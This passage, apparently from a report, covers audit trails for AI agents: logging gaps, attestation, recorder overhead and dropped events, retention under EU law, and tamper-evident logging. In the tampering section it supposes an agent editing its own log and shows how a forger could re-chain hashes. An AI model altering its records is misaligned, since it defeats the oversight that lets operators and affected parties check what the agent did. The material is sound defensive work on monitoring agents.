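Microsoft rated the problem "important", one level below "critical", and completed a fix on 17 August. It didn't assign a CVE, the public identifier that security teams use to track vulnerabilities, and told Korman that it had no plans to inform customers. It first explained that CVEs are for fixes that customers must install themselves, and later that the problem was not critical. Korman concedes that the second reason fits Microsoft's policy, but he disagrees with the policy. His complaint about Microsoft's silence seems justified, because customers who use these logs in lawsuits or to show compliance with privacy law had no way of knowing that entries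 might be missing, and the fix doesn't restore missing entries. The gap may also have existed since at least August 2024, when another researcher, Michael Bargury, presented it at a security conference, according to heise online's *AI assistant* (2025).

Korman gives no technical cause, but how the log records Copilot's file reads may be relevant. When Copilot reads a file, the file appears in a record of the user's interaction with Copilot instead of in the usual file-access entry. The trail was therefore complete only if that record listed every file. Korman thinks it right to keep the two kinds of entry apart, since the user did not open the file directly. But the file store could still write its own entry for every read, naming both Copilot and the user, and that entry would not depend on how Copilot composed its answer.

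After the fix, Office 365 for IT Pros repeated the kind of request that had caused the problem, and the entry listed the files. That is good evidence about one request on one day, but Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) shows why one test isn't enough. Microsoft publishes a list of the administrative actions that it logs in Copilot Studio, its product for building agents. Datadog's researchers performed actions from the list, waited 24 hours and searched for the entries. Four types were missing, including changes to an agent's sign-in requirements and to its conversation logging. Datadog confirmed that Microsoft had fixed all four by October 2025, but in November two were missing again. By early 2026 their entries appeared only some of the time, and in March Microsoft's engineers said that they could not reproduce the fault. An organisation that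 depends on such a log would have to test it regularly, and the tests would still cover only the actions that someone thought to try.

### What attested hardware would add

Readers outside the company otherwise have to trust the operator that the recorder was running, but attestation can replace part of that trust. As a machine starts, a security chip stores a hash of each piece of software that loads. It then signs these hashes with a key that never leaves the chip. A customer can check whether one of them matches the hash of a recorder whose code an independent expert has examined. A match is good evidence that the operator loaded that recorder and not a modified one.

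In Anderson's terms, attestation supports the claim that the recorder is tamper-proof, but it doesn't establish that every action invokes the recorder. If Mara's company had an attested recorder in its gateway, the script would still bypass the gateway, and the recorder would miss the script's actions even while working as designed. With Copilot, attestation could have confirmed that Microsoft was running its official software, but the gap was in that software.

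An operator can narrow this difference by putting more of the system under attestation. If the database accepts commands only with a key that only the attested recorder holds, then every command that succeeds must have gone through the recorder. This is much closer to complete mediation, but only for that database and only if no other key works. Someone has to check the administrators' accounts and the procedures for repairs and restoring backups, which is why Saltzer and Schroeder included recovery and maintenance in their rule.

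A hash taken at start-up also doesn't show whether an attacker later exploited a flaw in the running program. The best protection against that is to meet Anderson's requirement that people be able to examine the whole mechanism. People could feasibly examine AgentSight's main program, which has about 6,000 lines of code, but it relies on the Linux kernel, which has many millions. Anderson also assumes working hardware and adequate physical security. A customer who relies on attestation makes the same assumptions and has to trust the chip's maker as well.

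## How much does recording cost, and how long are records kept?

A recorder in the right place still fails if the operator turns it off because it slows the work, or deletes its entries to save money. *eAudit* (Sekar, Kimm and Aich, 2024), a study of recorders that log system calls, warns that operators may turn off a recorder that slows the system during busy periods, and an attacker could then act unrecorded.

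### Time added to an agent's work

Bindschaedler and colleagues timed the Flight Recorder on 10,000 synthetic events, repeating the test 30 times on one computer. They began with plain logging in JSON, a common text format for structured data, and added one feature at a time. In the table, a microsecond (µs) is a millionth of a second, and the 99th percentile is the time within which 99 in 100 entries finish.

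| What the recorder does | Median time per entry | 99th percentile | Bytes per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes plain JSON | 20.3 µs | 30.7 µs | 272 |
| Writes structured fields in a compact binary format | 6.0 µs | 10.0 µs | 476 |
| Also links each entry to the previous one by a hash | 48.2 µs | 76.8 µs | 477 |
| Also seals every 100 entries as a batch | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 |
| Also signs each batch for publication | 47.6 µs | 30 ms | 512 |

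The full system adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event to plain logging, which already takes 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes. The paper's headline claim is that the system "adds" about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, but these are the totals for writing an entry. Almost all the extra time comes from computing the hashes. The additional fields add no time, because the binary format is faster to write than JSON.

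The 30-millisecond delay applies only to the one entry in a hundred that closes a batch, when the recorder prepares and signs a transaction for a public blockchain. These transactions cost about $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network. The measured delay doesn't include sending the transaction, which a production system would do in the background.

Bindschaedler and colleagues also replayed 38 real events from five runs of a programming agent. The full system took about 14 microseconds longer than plain logging, which took 2.4. That is a larger multiple than in the synthetic test, but both times are tiny compared with the time taken by the work being recorded. If an agent makes 10,000 tool calls that last two seconds each, the calls take about five and a half hours. Going by the synthetic test, recording them would take about half a second, plus roughly three seconds for the 100 batches.

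Recorders in the operating system add more overhead because they also process the many small events behind each tool call. Bao and colleagues gave Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, three tasks and ran each five times with and without a recorder. They also tested AgentLoupe with its labels switched off, so it only captured events.

| Task | Time without a recorder | AgentLoupe | AgentLoupe without labels | AgentSight |
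|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 167.14 s | +4.5% | +1.7% | +4.5% |
| Writing code | 100.40 s | +8.0% | +3.1% | +2.5% |
| Compiling a program | 23.00 s | +7.7% | −0.1% | +1.7% |

Most of AgentLoupe's overhead therefore comes from the labels, which also let it trace a scheduled job back to a conversation. The figure of −0.1% would mean that the recorder made the computer slightly faster, so it must be due to chance, and we can learn little from differences of a percentage point or two between the tools. *AgentSight* reports 3.4%, 4.9% and 0.4% for similar tasks, from three runs each with an older version of Claude Code. For writing code, its figure is about twice what Bao and colleagues measured for the same tool. Neither paper reports how much the individual runs varied. Bao and colleagues do mention that network delays and the number of exchanges with the model vary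 between runs, and on long tasks these outweigh the recorder's overhead.

Eight extra seconds on a 100-second job are unlikely to make anyone turn a recorder off. But these agents spent much of their time waiting for the model, and agents produce few events while they wait.

### Entries lost under load

When a recorder runs in the kernel, a probe usually puts each event into a buffer, a reserved area of memory, and a separate program called the collector moves the entries to disk. When events arrive faster than the collector can process them, the buffer fills up, and the recorder has to discard events or make the programs it is recording wait.

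Sekar and colleagues measured how many events recorders lose and how much they slow a program, using a test program that imitates a mail server. They chose it because they knew in advance how many system calls it would make and could count how many reached the log. CamFlow, a research system, lost about 66% of the events they counted, and another, ProvBPF, lost 98%. Sysdig, a widely used tool, captured everything only after the researchers slowed the test program to about a third of its speed. Linux's standard recorder, auditd, lost no events, but the program took eight times as long to run. These losses and delays are large for a test with a single thread on a small computer, although the researchers had configured the recorders to log far more than most operators would, including every read and write by every program.

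A larger buffer helps with a short burst, but it still fills up if the collector is too slow on average. It also leaves more entries in memory, where an intruder can destroy them before they reach the disk. Sekar and colleagues built eAudit to process events faster instead. It encodes each event compactly and uses two levels of buffer, so that processor cores compete less for the same memory. In their own tests, it lost no events under loads where the best earlier systems lost over 90%. Its overhead was 4.5% on the mail-server test and a script that repeatedly starts the same small program.

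The loss is more serious when one program can cause another's entries to be lost. *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) calls a process that generates events at a very high rate a "super producer". Most recorders send events from all programs to the same collector, so a super producer can crowd out other programs' entries. It needs no special privileges or malicious code, since a complex web application with enough visitors can become one.

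Jiang and colleagues ran a busy web application on a server alongside a second application with a security flaw, then attacked the flawed one. They repeated this 120 times for each recorder under each of two ways of dividing the server's resources. Three common recorders, including Sysdig and Linux's own, logged plenty of ordinary web traffic but nothing of the intruder's connection in at least 107 of every 120 attempts.

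The result for auditd, Linux's recorder, seems to conflict with the finding by Sekar and colleagues that it loses nothing. The difference is probably due to load, since their test program was a single task that auditd could slow down enough to keep up with, while the web application handled many visitors at once. The settings may also have differed. An operator can't infer from one test that a recorder never drops events.

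Recorders designed to drop nothing instead take processor time from every program on the machine. In the same study, such recorders slowed three common server applications by up to 59.1% on average when a super producer was running. An attacker could use this to bring down a service. The operating system's limits on each program did not prevent the slowdown, because the system counted the time as the recorder's rather than that of the program that caused the work.

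NoDrop, the recorder that Jiang and colleagues built, makes each program process its own log entries. Each thread, a separate line of work within a program, has its own buffer. When that buffer is full, the thread must stop and process the entries with its own share of processor time before it can continue. A super producer therefore slows itself down rather than other programs. NoDrop missed none of the 120 attacks in either setting and slowed the three server applications by 4.0% on average.

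A company that runs agents can make a similar choice for each level of record. Tool calls are rare, often one every few seconds, and the Flight Recorder could write thousands of entries in that time. The scaffold can therefore hold each call until its entry is safely stored, with a barely noticeable delay. System calls are so frequent that waiting for each one would slow the agent too much, so an operator may prefer a recorder that occasionally drops an event. If the recorder doesn't mark these gaps, an investigator may conclude that nothing happened instead of looking for evidence elsewhere. AgentLoupe, for example, captures at most about 128 kilobytes of each piece of model traffic, and marks the record when it has cut the text short or lost part of it.

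Audit systems designed to keep logs safe from an attacker who controls the operating system can still fail to record events. In *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability*, Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) examined such systems and found that inefficient processing kept them from producing entries for the vast majority of attack events.

### How much storage a trail needs

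Logs of system events take up a lot of space. In the study by Sekar and colleagues, three minutes of the mail-server test produced 9 gigabytes of log with Sysdig, 26 with auditd and 41 with CamFlow. Real machines are rarely that busy, but even at a tenth of Sysdig's rate, a machine would fill more than 400 gigabytes a day. The log format makes a large difference. When both tools used their binary formats, eAudit's logs were about 11 times smaller than Sysdig's, and still about six times smaller after ordinary compression.

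Model calls, by contrast, take up space because they repeat earlier content. As the README job showed, the scaffold sends the model the whole history at every call, with the latest results added at the end. A recorder that stores each request in full therefore stores each tool result again with every later call.

Suppose every call adds *k* tokens to the history. The first request contains *k* tokens, the second 2*k*, and the last of *n* requests contains *nk*. The total is

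*k* + 2*k* + 3*k* + … + *nk* = *kn*(*n* + 1)/2

which grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. For a run of 200 calls that add 1,000 tokens each, this comes to 1,000 × 200 × 201 / 2 = 20.1 million tokens. At about 4 bytes of text per token, the log takes up about 80 megabytes. If the recorder stores only what each call added, it needs 200,000 tokens, or 0.8 megabytes. Doubling the run to 400 calls doubles the small log to 1.6 megabytes but makes the full one four times as large, about 320 megabytes.

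A model can only take in a limited amount of text, so the scaffold eventually has to shorten the history it sends. From then on, the log grows in proportion to the number of calls rather than the square of that number, because no request can exceed the limit. The log is still much larger than one that records only what each call adds.

If the recorder stores only the additions, a reader who wants to know what the model saw at call 150 has to put the first 150 additions back together. The result is correct only if the scaffold never changed anything earlier in the list, and scaffolds do make such changes. Codex replaces a long history with a shorter one, and another scaffold might cut a long tool output that the model has already used. The recorder therefore has to store every such change as a separate entry. It can also store a hash of each complete request, which takes only 32 bytes with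 a common method. A reader who rebuilds the request can then compute its hash and check whether it matches. This gives nearly the same assurance as storing the full text, in about a hundredth of the space in this example.

With this method, a one-terabyte disk holds the text of over a million runs like the one above. Storage is therefore a weak reason to delete records of model calls and tool calls, even if it is a good one for system events. (The network's activations would need far more space than either.)

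### What companies throw away

Help Net Security's *Companies are discarding the logs they need to catch a breach* reports on a survey of 450 senior IT managers at large enterprises. Half of the organisations discard or never collect part of their logs. These organisations leave out 86% of their logs on average, even after filtering and merging entries. Many also limit how long they keep the rest. Two thirds said their approach to logs costs more than it is worth. On average, a large enterprise spends close to $2.5 million a year on logging tools.

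Dynatrace, which commissioned the survey, sells monitoring software and benefits if customers think their current tools are too expensive. The survey also covers logs of every kind, and many of the discarded entries may be routine messages that no investigator would need. It is better evidence of how companies decide which logs to keep. According to Help Net Security, the teams that set retention periods are usually responsible for spending, while the security teams that need the logs after a break-in have separate goals and may not know what has been deleted. Companies also pay to take in and search the data, so the total cost can be high even where disk space is cheap.

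AI adds to the pressure, since companies that use it report that their log volume has risen sharply in the past year. Many of them already find that their logs show only part of what happens inside their AI applications.

Sampling, which means recording only a fraction of events, is one common way to save money. An engineer can learn how long tool calls usually take from a log of one call in a hundred, but someone using the same log to investigate a deleted table has a 99% chance of finding no entry for the command that deleted it.

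### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act sets a minimum retention period for the logs of systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for the uses listed in its Annex III, such as recruitment, and certain products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Most programming agents would probably fall outside both annexes, but the hiring agent that Chan and colleagues imagine would fall under Annex III.

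Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and monitor it in use. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for systems that identify people at a distance from biometric data, such as their faces. Those systems must record at least the start and end of each use, the database they searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

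For every other high-risk system, the provider has to decide which events are relevant. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that the usual records of inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors are not enough to comply when people and AI share the work. It attributes many serious failures to confusion over who was responsible for what, or to human oversight in name only. Mara's approval, given on a screen that named no database, is an example. The paper's reading of the law is open to dispute, since Article 12 explicitly requires a record of the people involved only for biometric systems, but its argument seems sound as advice on what investigators need.

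Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose. The minimum is six months, according to *Obligations on providers*, a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, particularly those that protect personal data, can change the period.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendments became law on 27 July 2026. The new dates, which FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) also lists, are 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I.

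The Omnibus also gave the European Commission's AI Office a new power that may matter more to an investigator than the general minimum. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the Office can order an operator to retain all data and documents that the Office considers necessary to assess compliance, and an operator that disobeys risks a fine. This power covers AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines and, with some exceptions, AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model.

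Such an order can preserve only records that still exist. The Office has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine, but an operator may be free to delete its logs after six months. If a complaint arrives in the second year, the operator may already have deleted the evidence without breaking any rule.

### Reasons to keep more, and reasons to keep less

The argument for keeping records for a long time is that harm is often discovered late. Sekar and colleagues note that sophisticated intrusions can go undetected for many months, and bias in a hiring agent may take as long to notice. Nobody can tell in advance which entries will matter. For example, the list of tables that Mara's agent read would have looked routine until the wrong table disappeared.

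But if any entry might matter, an operator has a reason to keep everything, including the near-complete record of a user's life that worries Chan and colleagues. The trail also records the people around the agent. Mara's approvals show when she was working and how quickly she clicked, and her employer could use them to judge her performance. The agent's transcripts may contain letters from customers who never dealt with the agent, and a store of such transcripts is a target for theft.

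Under the GDPR, the European data-protection law, an organisation may process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose (data minimisation) and may keep the data in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. The chance that data might be useful one day is a poor justification under either rule. Investigating incidents is a legitimate purpose, but an operator that keeps the full text of a customer's letter for that purpose has to explain why it needs the full text and for how long.

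A common compromise is to keep the outline of each entry for years and its contents for a few weeks. The outline might contain the time, the tool, the policy decision and a hash of the arguments. After the contents are deleted, the outline still shows that an action took place and that a check allowed it, but the hash can only confirm a copy of the arguments that someone else has kept. The hash doesn't fully protect privacy either. If the hidden value is one of a few thousand customer numbers, anyone can compute the hash of each number and see which one matches.

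The Flight Recorder reduces this conflict by encrypting the contents of each event with a separate key. It stores the encrypted contents apart from the log, which holds only hashes and basic facts such as the tool's name and the time. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and cannot read the contents of the others. When the retention period ends, the operator destroys the keys, which makes the contents unreadable but leaves the log intact.

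Erasing one person's data this way is difficult because the recorder derives each event's key from a batch key. Anyone who holds the batch key can therefore recreate an event key that the operator has deleted. The operator has to either destroy the batch key, which makes all 100 events unreadable, or replace it in a way that preserves access to the other 99. The batch key also weakens the protection against readers who look at more than they need, because a court that obtains it can open every event in the batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge both limits and don't claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR. Compliance depends partly on whether someone could link the remaining facts to a person.

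When several parties hold parts of a trail, no single operator can decide how long the whole trail lasts. Suppose agents A and B belong to different companies, and A's company deletes its entries after 30 days while B's keeps them for a year. Six months later, B's log still refers to the request from A, but A's record of that request is gone, so the trail no longer leads back to Mara. The model's provider may not have kept any records.

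The people harmed by an agent are usually in the weakest position, because they choose none of these periods. Suppose the lost table held a small retailer's orders, and Mara's company tells the retailer three months later. The retailer's own records show only that its orders stopped arriving. It needs the company's audit trail to learn whether a human approved the deletion, but the company may have deleted that trail after 30 days. The six-month minimum would not help, because a database maintenance agent is probably not a high-risk system under the AI Act.

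## Can entries be changed or removed without trace?

Suppose the retailer asks in time, and Mara's company hands over its audit trail. One entry shows Mara approving the deletion of "orders" on production. The retailer can't tell from the text whether the recorder wrote that entry at the time or someone at the company typed it last week.

### Who might alter a trail, and how

An agent that runs shell commands may have the same file access as the scaffold that writes the log, so it might be able to edit its own record. An intruder who takes over the machine has a reason to edit the log to hide the break-in. The operator owns the machine and may want to change the log to make events look more favorable after a customer complains.

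Log designs differ in how long they assume the machine or person keeping the log can be trusted. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, consider a machine that works honestly until an attacker captures it, and they try to protect the entries it logged before then. This fits an intruder, or an agent that starts to misbehave partway through a run. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assume that the party keeping the log may be dishonest from the first entry, which fits an operator in a dispute. A design that protects earlier entries from an intruder may not protect them from an operator who held the keys from the start.

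Bindschaedler and colleagues list four changes that such a party might attempt:

- **Edit:** rewrite the prompt on Mara's screen so that it names the production database.
- **Delete:** remove the entry for the policy check.
- **Reorder:** move Mara's approval from after the deletion to before it.
- **Fork:** keep two versions of the history, and show one to the retailer and the other to a regulator.

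### A hash chain worked by hand

Sharif's draft and the Flight Recorder both begin with a hash chain, in which every entry contains the hash of the entry before it. A real hash function such as SHA-256 produces 32 bytes and is impractical to compute by hand, so this example uses a toy function that multiplies the previous entry's hash by 7, adds the number of rows deleted (in thousands), and keeps the last two digits. In the example, an agent deletes four tables, and "orders" is the second.

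| Entry | Rows deleted (thousands) | Previous hash, stored in the entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 00 | 7 × 0 + 5 = 05 |
| 2 | 40 | 05 | 7 × 5 + 40 = 75 |
| 3 | 8 | 75 | 7 × 75 + 8 = 533, so 33 |
| 4 | 3 | 33 | 7 × 33 + 3 = 234, so 34 |

The log contains only the first three columns, and a reader recomputes the last one. If someone changes entry 2 from 40 to 4, the reader gets 7 × 5 + 4 = 39, but entry 3 still contains 75, so the chain is broken. Deleting entry 2 also breaks it, because entry 3 would then follow entry 1, whose hash is 05.

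The last entry, entry 4, has no such protection. Changing it from 3 to 9 changes its hash from 34 to 40, but no later entry contains the 34, so checking the chain doesn't reveal the change. Deleting the entry leaves a valid chain of three entries.

The toy hash is easy to match, since 140 in entry 2 also gives 75. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a match for SHA-256. But a forger doesn't need one. After changing entry 2, they can write its new hash, 39, into entry 3, whose own hash becomes 81, and then write 81 into entry 4. The chain is consistent again. Computing a hash requires no secret, so anyone who can write to the file can do this, and at the speed of the Flight Recorder it would take about half a second for 10,000 entries. A chain is therefore useful only if a secret key or a copy of a recent hash is out of the forger's reach.

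### Keys that the recorder erases

A recorder with a secret key can compute a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that depends on both the text and the key. Someone without the key can't produce the right tag for a changed text. But the recorder needs the key on its own machine, where an intruder can find it.

The solution is to replace the key after every entry and erase the old one. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee described the resulting property, forward integrity, in 1997, and Bellare and Yee (2001), in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography*, later treated the idea more generally. Schneier and Kelsey's version, which they published in full as *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), works like this:

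1. Before the log starts, the recorder's machine and a second, trusted machine share a secret key.
2. The recorder writes an entry, adds it to the hash chain, and uses the key to compute a tag for the newest hash. Because that hash depends on the whole chain, the tag vouches for every entry so far.
3. The recorder replaces the key with the key's hash and erases the old key.
4. Later, the trusted machine starts from the original key, hashes it again and again to recover each later key, and checks the tags.

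Suppose an intruder takes over after entry 300. They find the key for entry 301 but can't run the hash backwards to get an earlier one, so they can't forge any of the first 300 entries. They can delete those entries, but to make the shortened log look complete they would need a valid closing entry where it now stops, and that requires a key that no longer exists. They also can't claim that the log never existed, because the trusted machine has a record of its start. However, if the intruder arrives in the short time after the recorder has written an entry but before it has replaced the key, that entry is unprotected.

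All this depends on the trusted machine, since anyone with the original key can compute every later key and forge the whole log. If Mara's company owns both machines, the method protects the company from intruders but doesn't assure the retailer that the company itself left the log unaltered. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter note in *Efficient, Compromise Resilient and Append-Only Cryptographic Schemes for Secure Audit Logging* that the public cannot verify schemes with shared secret keys.

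### Sealing an entry before the intruder can reach it

A break-in usually leaves entries in the log, because the recorder logs the system calls the intruder uses to gain control. But an intruder who gains control while those entries are still in the recorder's buffer can alter them, so the recorder has to compute an event's tag and replace the key before the event enters the buffer.

Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues built Nitro, a recorder inside the Linux kernel that seals log entries with keys and then overwrites those keys (*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, 2025). By the time an intruder has full control, the keys that sealed the record of the break-in are already gone.

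Nitro combines the tags of all entries into one running tag and occasionally stores an encrypted copy of it with the log. The encryption prevents an attack that works on an earlier recorder, KennyLoggings. KennyLoggings stores a readable tag with each entry, so an intruder can delete the newest entries and replace the current tag with an old one, and the shortened log still passes the check. If a Nitro log fails the check, an auditor can find the last stored copy that still matches and rely on everything before it.

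Computing a tag for every system call is a lot of work. When Zhao and colleagues added their method to eAudit, the fast recorder by Sekar and colleagues, without redesigning it, its overhead rose about 5.8 times and its data loss about 35 times. Nitro avoids most of this by giving each processor core its own key and by moving data out of the kernel less often. In their version of the mail-server test, the recorders lost the following share of the log:

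| Recorder | Seals entries? | Share of log lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nitro | Yes | 0.37% |
| eAudit | No | 1.94% |
| eAudit with sealing added | Yes | 35.67% |
| QuickLog2, an earlier secure recorder | Yes | 93.92% |

Sealing a log is of little use if the log has lost nine-tenths of its entries. Even a small loss could mislead an auditor, because the check would presumably fail if an entry disappeared after Nitro sealed it, and the auditor might mistake overload for tampering. Zhao and colleagues report that Nitro performs 10 to 25 times better than earlier systems under stress and 2 to 10 times better on everyday workloads.

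Nitro's designers also tried two attack scenarios from earlier research, 20 times each. Nitro detected the altered log every time and correctly identified the entries that were still intact. These tests add little to the paper's mathematical proof that undetected tampering would require breaking the underlying cryptography. The proof assumes that an intruder can't read the kernel's secrets before gaining full control. It also assumes that an auditor holds the starting keys, so Nitro has the same weakness against a dishonest operator as Schneier and Kelsey's scheme. Nitro also can't stop an intruder from wiping the whole log off the disk, as its designers acknowledge.

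### Proving one entry without showing the rest

To check a handful of entries in a plain hash chain, the retailer would have to process every entry between each of them and the latest hash, including entries about other customers. Crosby and Wallach calculate that a chain might need an 800-megabyte trace to prove that one randomly chosen event belongs to a log of 80 million. Their prototype uses a Merkle tree and needs only 3 kilobytes for the same proof.

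A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs. In an example from transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*, a log has four records, whose hashes are A, B, D and F. Hashing A and B together gives C, and hashing D and F together gives G. Hashing C and G together gives H, the single hash at the top, which changes if any record changes. To prove that record 2 is in the log without revealing the other three records, the operator supplies record 2 and two hashes, A and G. The reader hashes the record to get B, hashes A and B together to get C, then hashes C and G together and checks that the result is H.

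The proof needs one hash per level, and each level has half as many hashes as the one below. A tree of 20 levels is therefore enough for a million entries, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The proof is then 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes, and doubling the log adds 32 bytes.

But the operator can build a tree over any entries, including false ones, so the reader must have obtained H before the operator had a reason to lie. In Crosby and Wallach's design, the operator signs and publishes a new top hash every time it adds an event. Auditors can then ask for proof that an event is in the log, and for proof that the log has only grown. For example, an auditor who holds the top hashes for the first three events and for the first seven receives a few hashes from inside the tree and uses them to recompute both top hashes. If the operator had replaced event 2 in between, no set of hashes would produce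 both.

A forked history passes these checks as long as each reader sees only one branch. Auditors therefore have to compare the top hashes they have received, or the operator has to publish those hashes where everyone sees the same ones. Certificate Transparency uses the same kind of tree in its public logs of the certificates that identify websites.

Crosby and Wallach argue that a log is not tamper-evident unless someone audits it, whatever its data structure. If the retailer first asks about the trail after its orders have disappeared, it has no earlier hash to compare with the current one, so it can't tell whether the company recently rebuilt the tree.

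Other companies may hold such a hash as a by-product of their work. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that machines write each other's latest hashes into their own logs, so that a forger would have to alter several logs at once. Delegation has a similar effect in the Flight Recorder, because the pointer in agent B's log is a hash of agent A's delegation entry. A's company can't later change that entry, or any entry before it in the chain, without contradicting B's log.

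Logs need a way to distinguish lawful deletion from tampering, since a missing entry looks the same whether someone removed it to comply with privacy law or to hide wrongdoing. In Sharif's draft, a "tombstone" record replaces the content of a deleted entry while preserving the chain. Crosby and Wallach label the branches of the tree with attributes of the events below them, so that an operator can delete old events under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted no others.

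### How the Flight Recorder did in tamper tests

The Flight Recorder combines these methods. It chains all events, builds a Merkle tree over each batch of 100, and hashes each tree's top hash together with the previous batch's result, so a missing batch leaves a visible gap. It then anchors the batch by posting the resulting 32-byte hash to a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain and no single party can easily rewrite. The events themselves stay with the operator.

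Bindschaedler and colleagues made each of the four changes at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events and ran the verifier. Eight positions were spread through the log, and the other two were the last two events.

| Change | No chain | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle batches | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
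| Fork | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The verifier raised no false alarms. The chain missed only the change to the last event, which was vulnerable for the same reason as entry 4 in the toy example. That event was one of the ten tested, so the detection rate was 90%. Testing all 10,000 positions would have given 99.99%, so the 90% doesn't mean that a forger has a one-in-ten chance of success.

The forger in the test also seems to change an event and then stop. The chain detected changes to the second-to-last event because the last event still contained the old hash, which a careful forger would have replaced. The Merkle batches detected every edit because the verifier compared the log with hashes committed when each batch closed. An operator who controlled those stored hashes could replace them too. According to the paper, detection rates depend on the evidence the verifier holds, and detecting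 a log cut short after a takeover requires a copy kept elsewhere. The result with anchoring is therefore the one that matters against an operator, who can't take back a hash that is already public.

In the fork test, the researchers recorded and anchored one history, recorded a second with a separate recorder, and compared the second with the first one's anchors. None of the forked batches matched. Without the anchors, both histories were consistent, so the verifier could not reject either.

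### The price of a shorter exposed window

Anchoring protects a batch of events only once its hash is public. Until then, someone who takes over the machine can rewrite the events. Smaller batches shorten this period but require more transactions. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculated the price of anchoring 100,000 events, at one event per second, on Ethereum and on a secondary blockchain that processes transactions more cheaply and settles them on Ethereum.

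| Events per batch | Exposed window | Price on Ethereum | Price on a secondary blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $688.50 | $0.23 |

They sent 100 transactions on a test network to measure how much computation each needs, but the dollar figures rest on assumed fees and an assumed price of $2,500 for Ethereum's currency. The 3,000-fold difference in price comes entirely from the assumed fees, which are 3,000 times higher on Ethereum than on the secondary chain. With these fees, logging an agent that works around the clock in 100-event batches would cost about $2 a day on the secondary chain and nearly $6,000 on Ethereum. Both fees fluctuate, but no plausible change in them would make Ethereum attractive for ordinary work.

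The window in the table also depends on how often the agent acts. If it makes one tool call every 30 seconds, a batch of 100 stays open for 50 minutes. The operator could close batches at fixed intervals instead, but might pay more per event. It could also postpone anchoring to keep recent events editable, so somebody outside the company has to check that the anchors arrive on schedule. A blockchain outage also keeps events editable, because the agent continues to work while its events wait to be anchored. Many of the secondary chains are vulnerable to outages because they rely on a single party to order transactions, although users can bypass that party by submitting directly to Ethereum.

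### Whom the reader has to trust

A blockchain is one of several places to keep a hash out of the operator's reach. They differ mainly in whom the reader must trust.

| Method | Whom or what the reader must trust | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage, which accepts new data but no changes | The device and whoever runs it | The operator may produce a different device, or none |
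| Signed digests, which are hashes that a key holder signs at intervals | The holder of the signing key | The holder can sign a second version |
| Transparency log, a public Merkle tree that a third party runs | The log's operator, and auditors who compare its top hashes | The parties may not have agreed on a log in advance |
| Timestamping authority, which signs a hash together with the time | The authority | The operator can have several versions stamped and choose one later |
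| Public blockchain | That the chain stays available and nobody can rewrite it | The reader may not know which account belongs to the recorder |

Write-once storage is the only one of these that can prevent changes. Schneier and Kelsey note that cryptography can reveal a deletion but not prevent it, and they mention writable CD-ROMs and paper printouts as media that can prevent it. Crosby and Wallach object that commercial write-once devices are secure only if they work correctly. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits.

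Amazon's cloud service, AWS, offers signed digests for its CloudTrail logs. These are adequate unless AWS is a party to the dispute. An inexpensive timestamp from an independent authority proves that an entry existed by a certain time, so the company couldn't have invented Mara's approval a week later.

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a public blockchain is the only method that doesn't require the parties to agree beforehand on whom to trust. A reader must still know which blockchain account belongs to the recorder, and the paper leaves the operator to publish this separately, for example in a signed statement. An operator with two accounts could anchor two histories and reveal only the convenient one, unless its customers already knew which account to check. The blockchain also doesn't store the entries, so if the operator loses or destroys them, the anchor shows only that some log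 existed.

The paper compares these methods by reasoning about trust, without testing them against each other. Its experiments only show what each layer of the Flight Recorder adds to the one below. The paper suggests that two companies that already share an auditor may do better with a transparency log or a timestamping authority, which are simpler and cheaper. That seems right for most customers of an agent. Regularly emailing hashes to the customer would protect the retailer about as well as a blockchain, as long as someone keeps them.

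### What a seal cannot show

Sealing preserves whatever the recorder wrote, including mistakes. If a command runs on production but a faulty tool wrapper outputs "staging", the recorder seals "staging", and every later check will confirm that nobody has altered the entry. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge the same limit in their log, which protects an event after it is inserted but can't prevent a client from inserting garbage.

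An intact chain also does not show that the record is complete. The Flight Recorder's links between batches reveal when a batch is missing, but not when somebody kept an event out of a batch before it closed.

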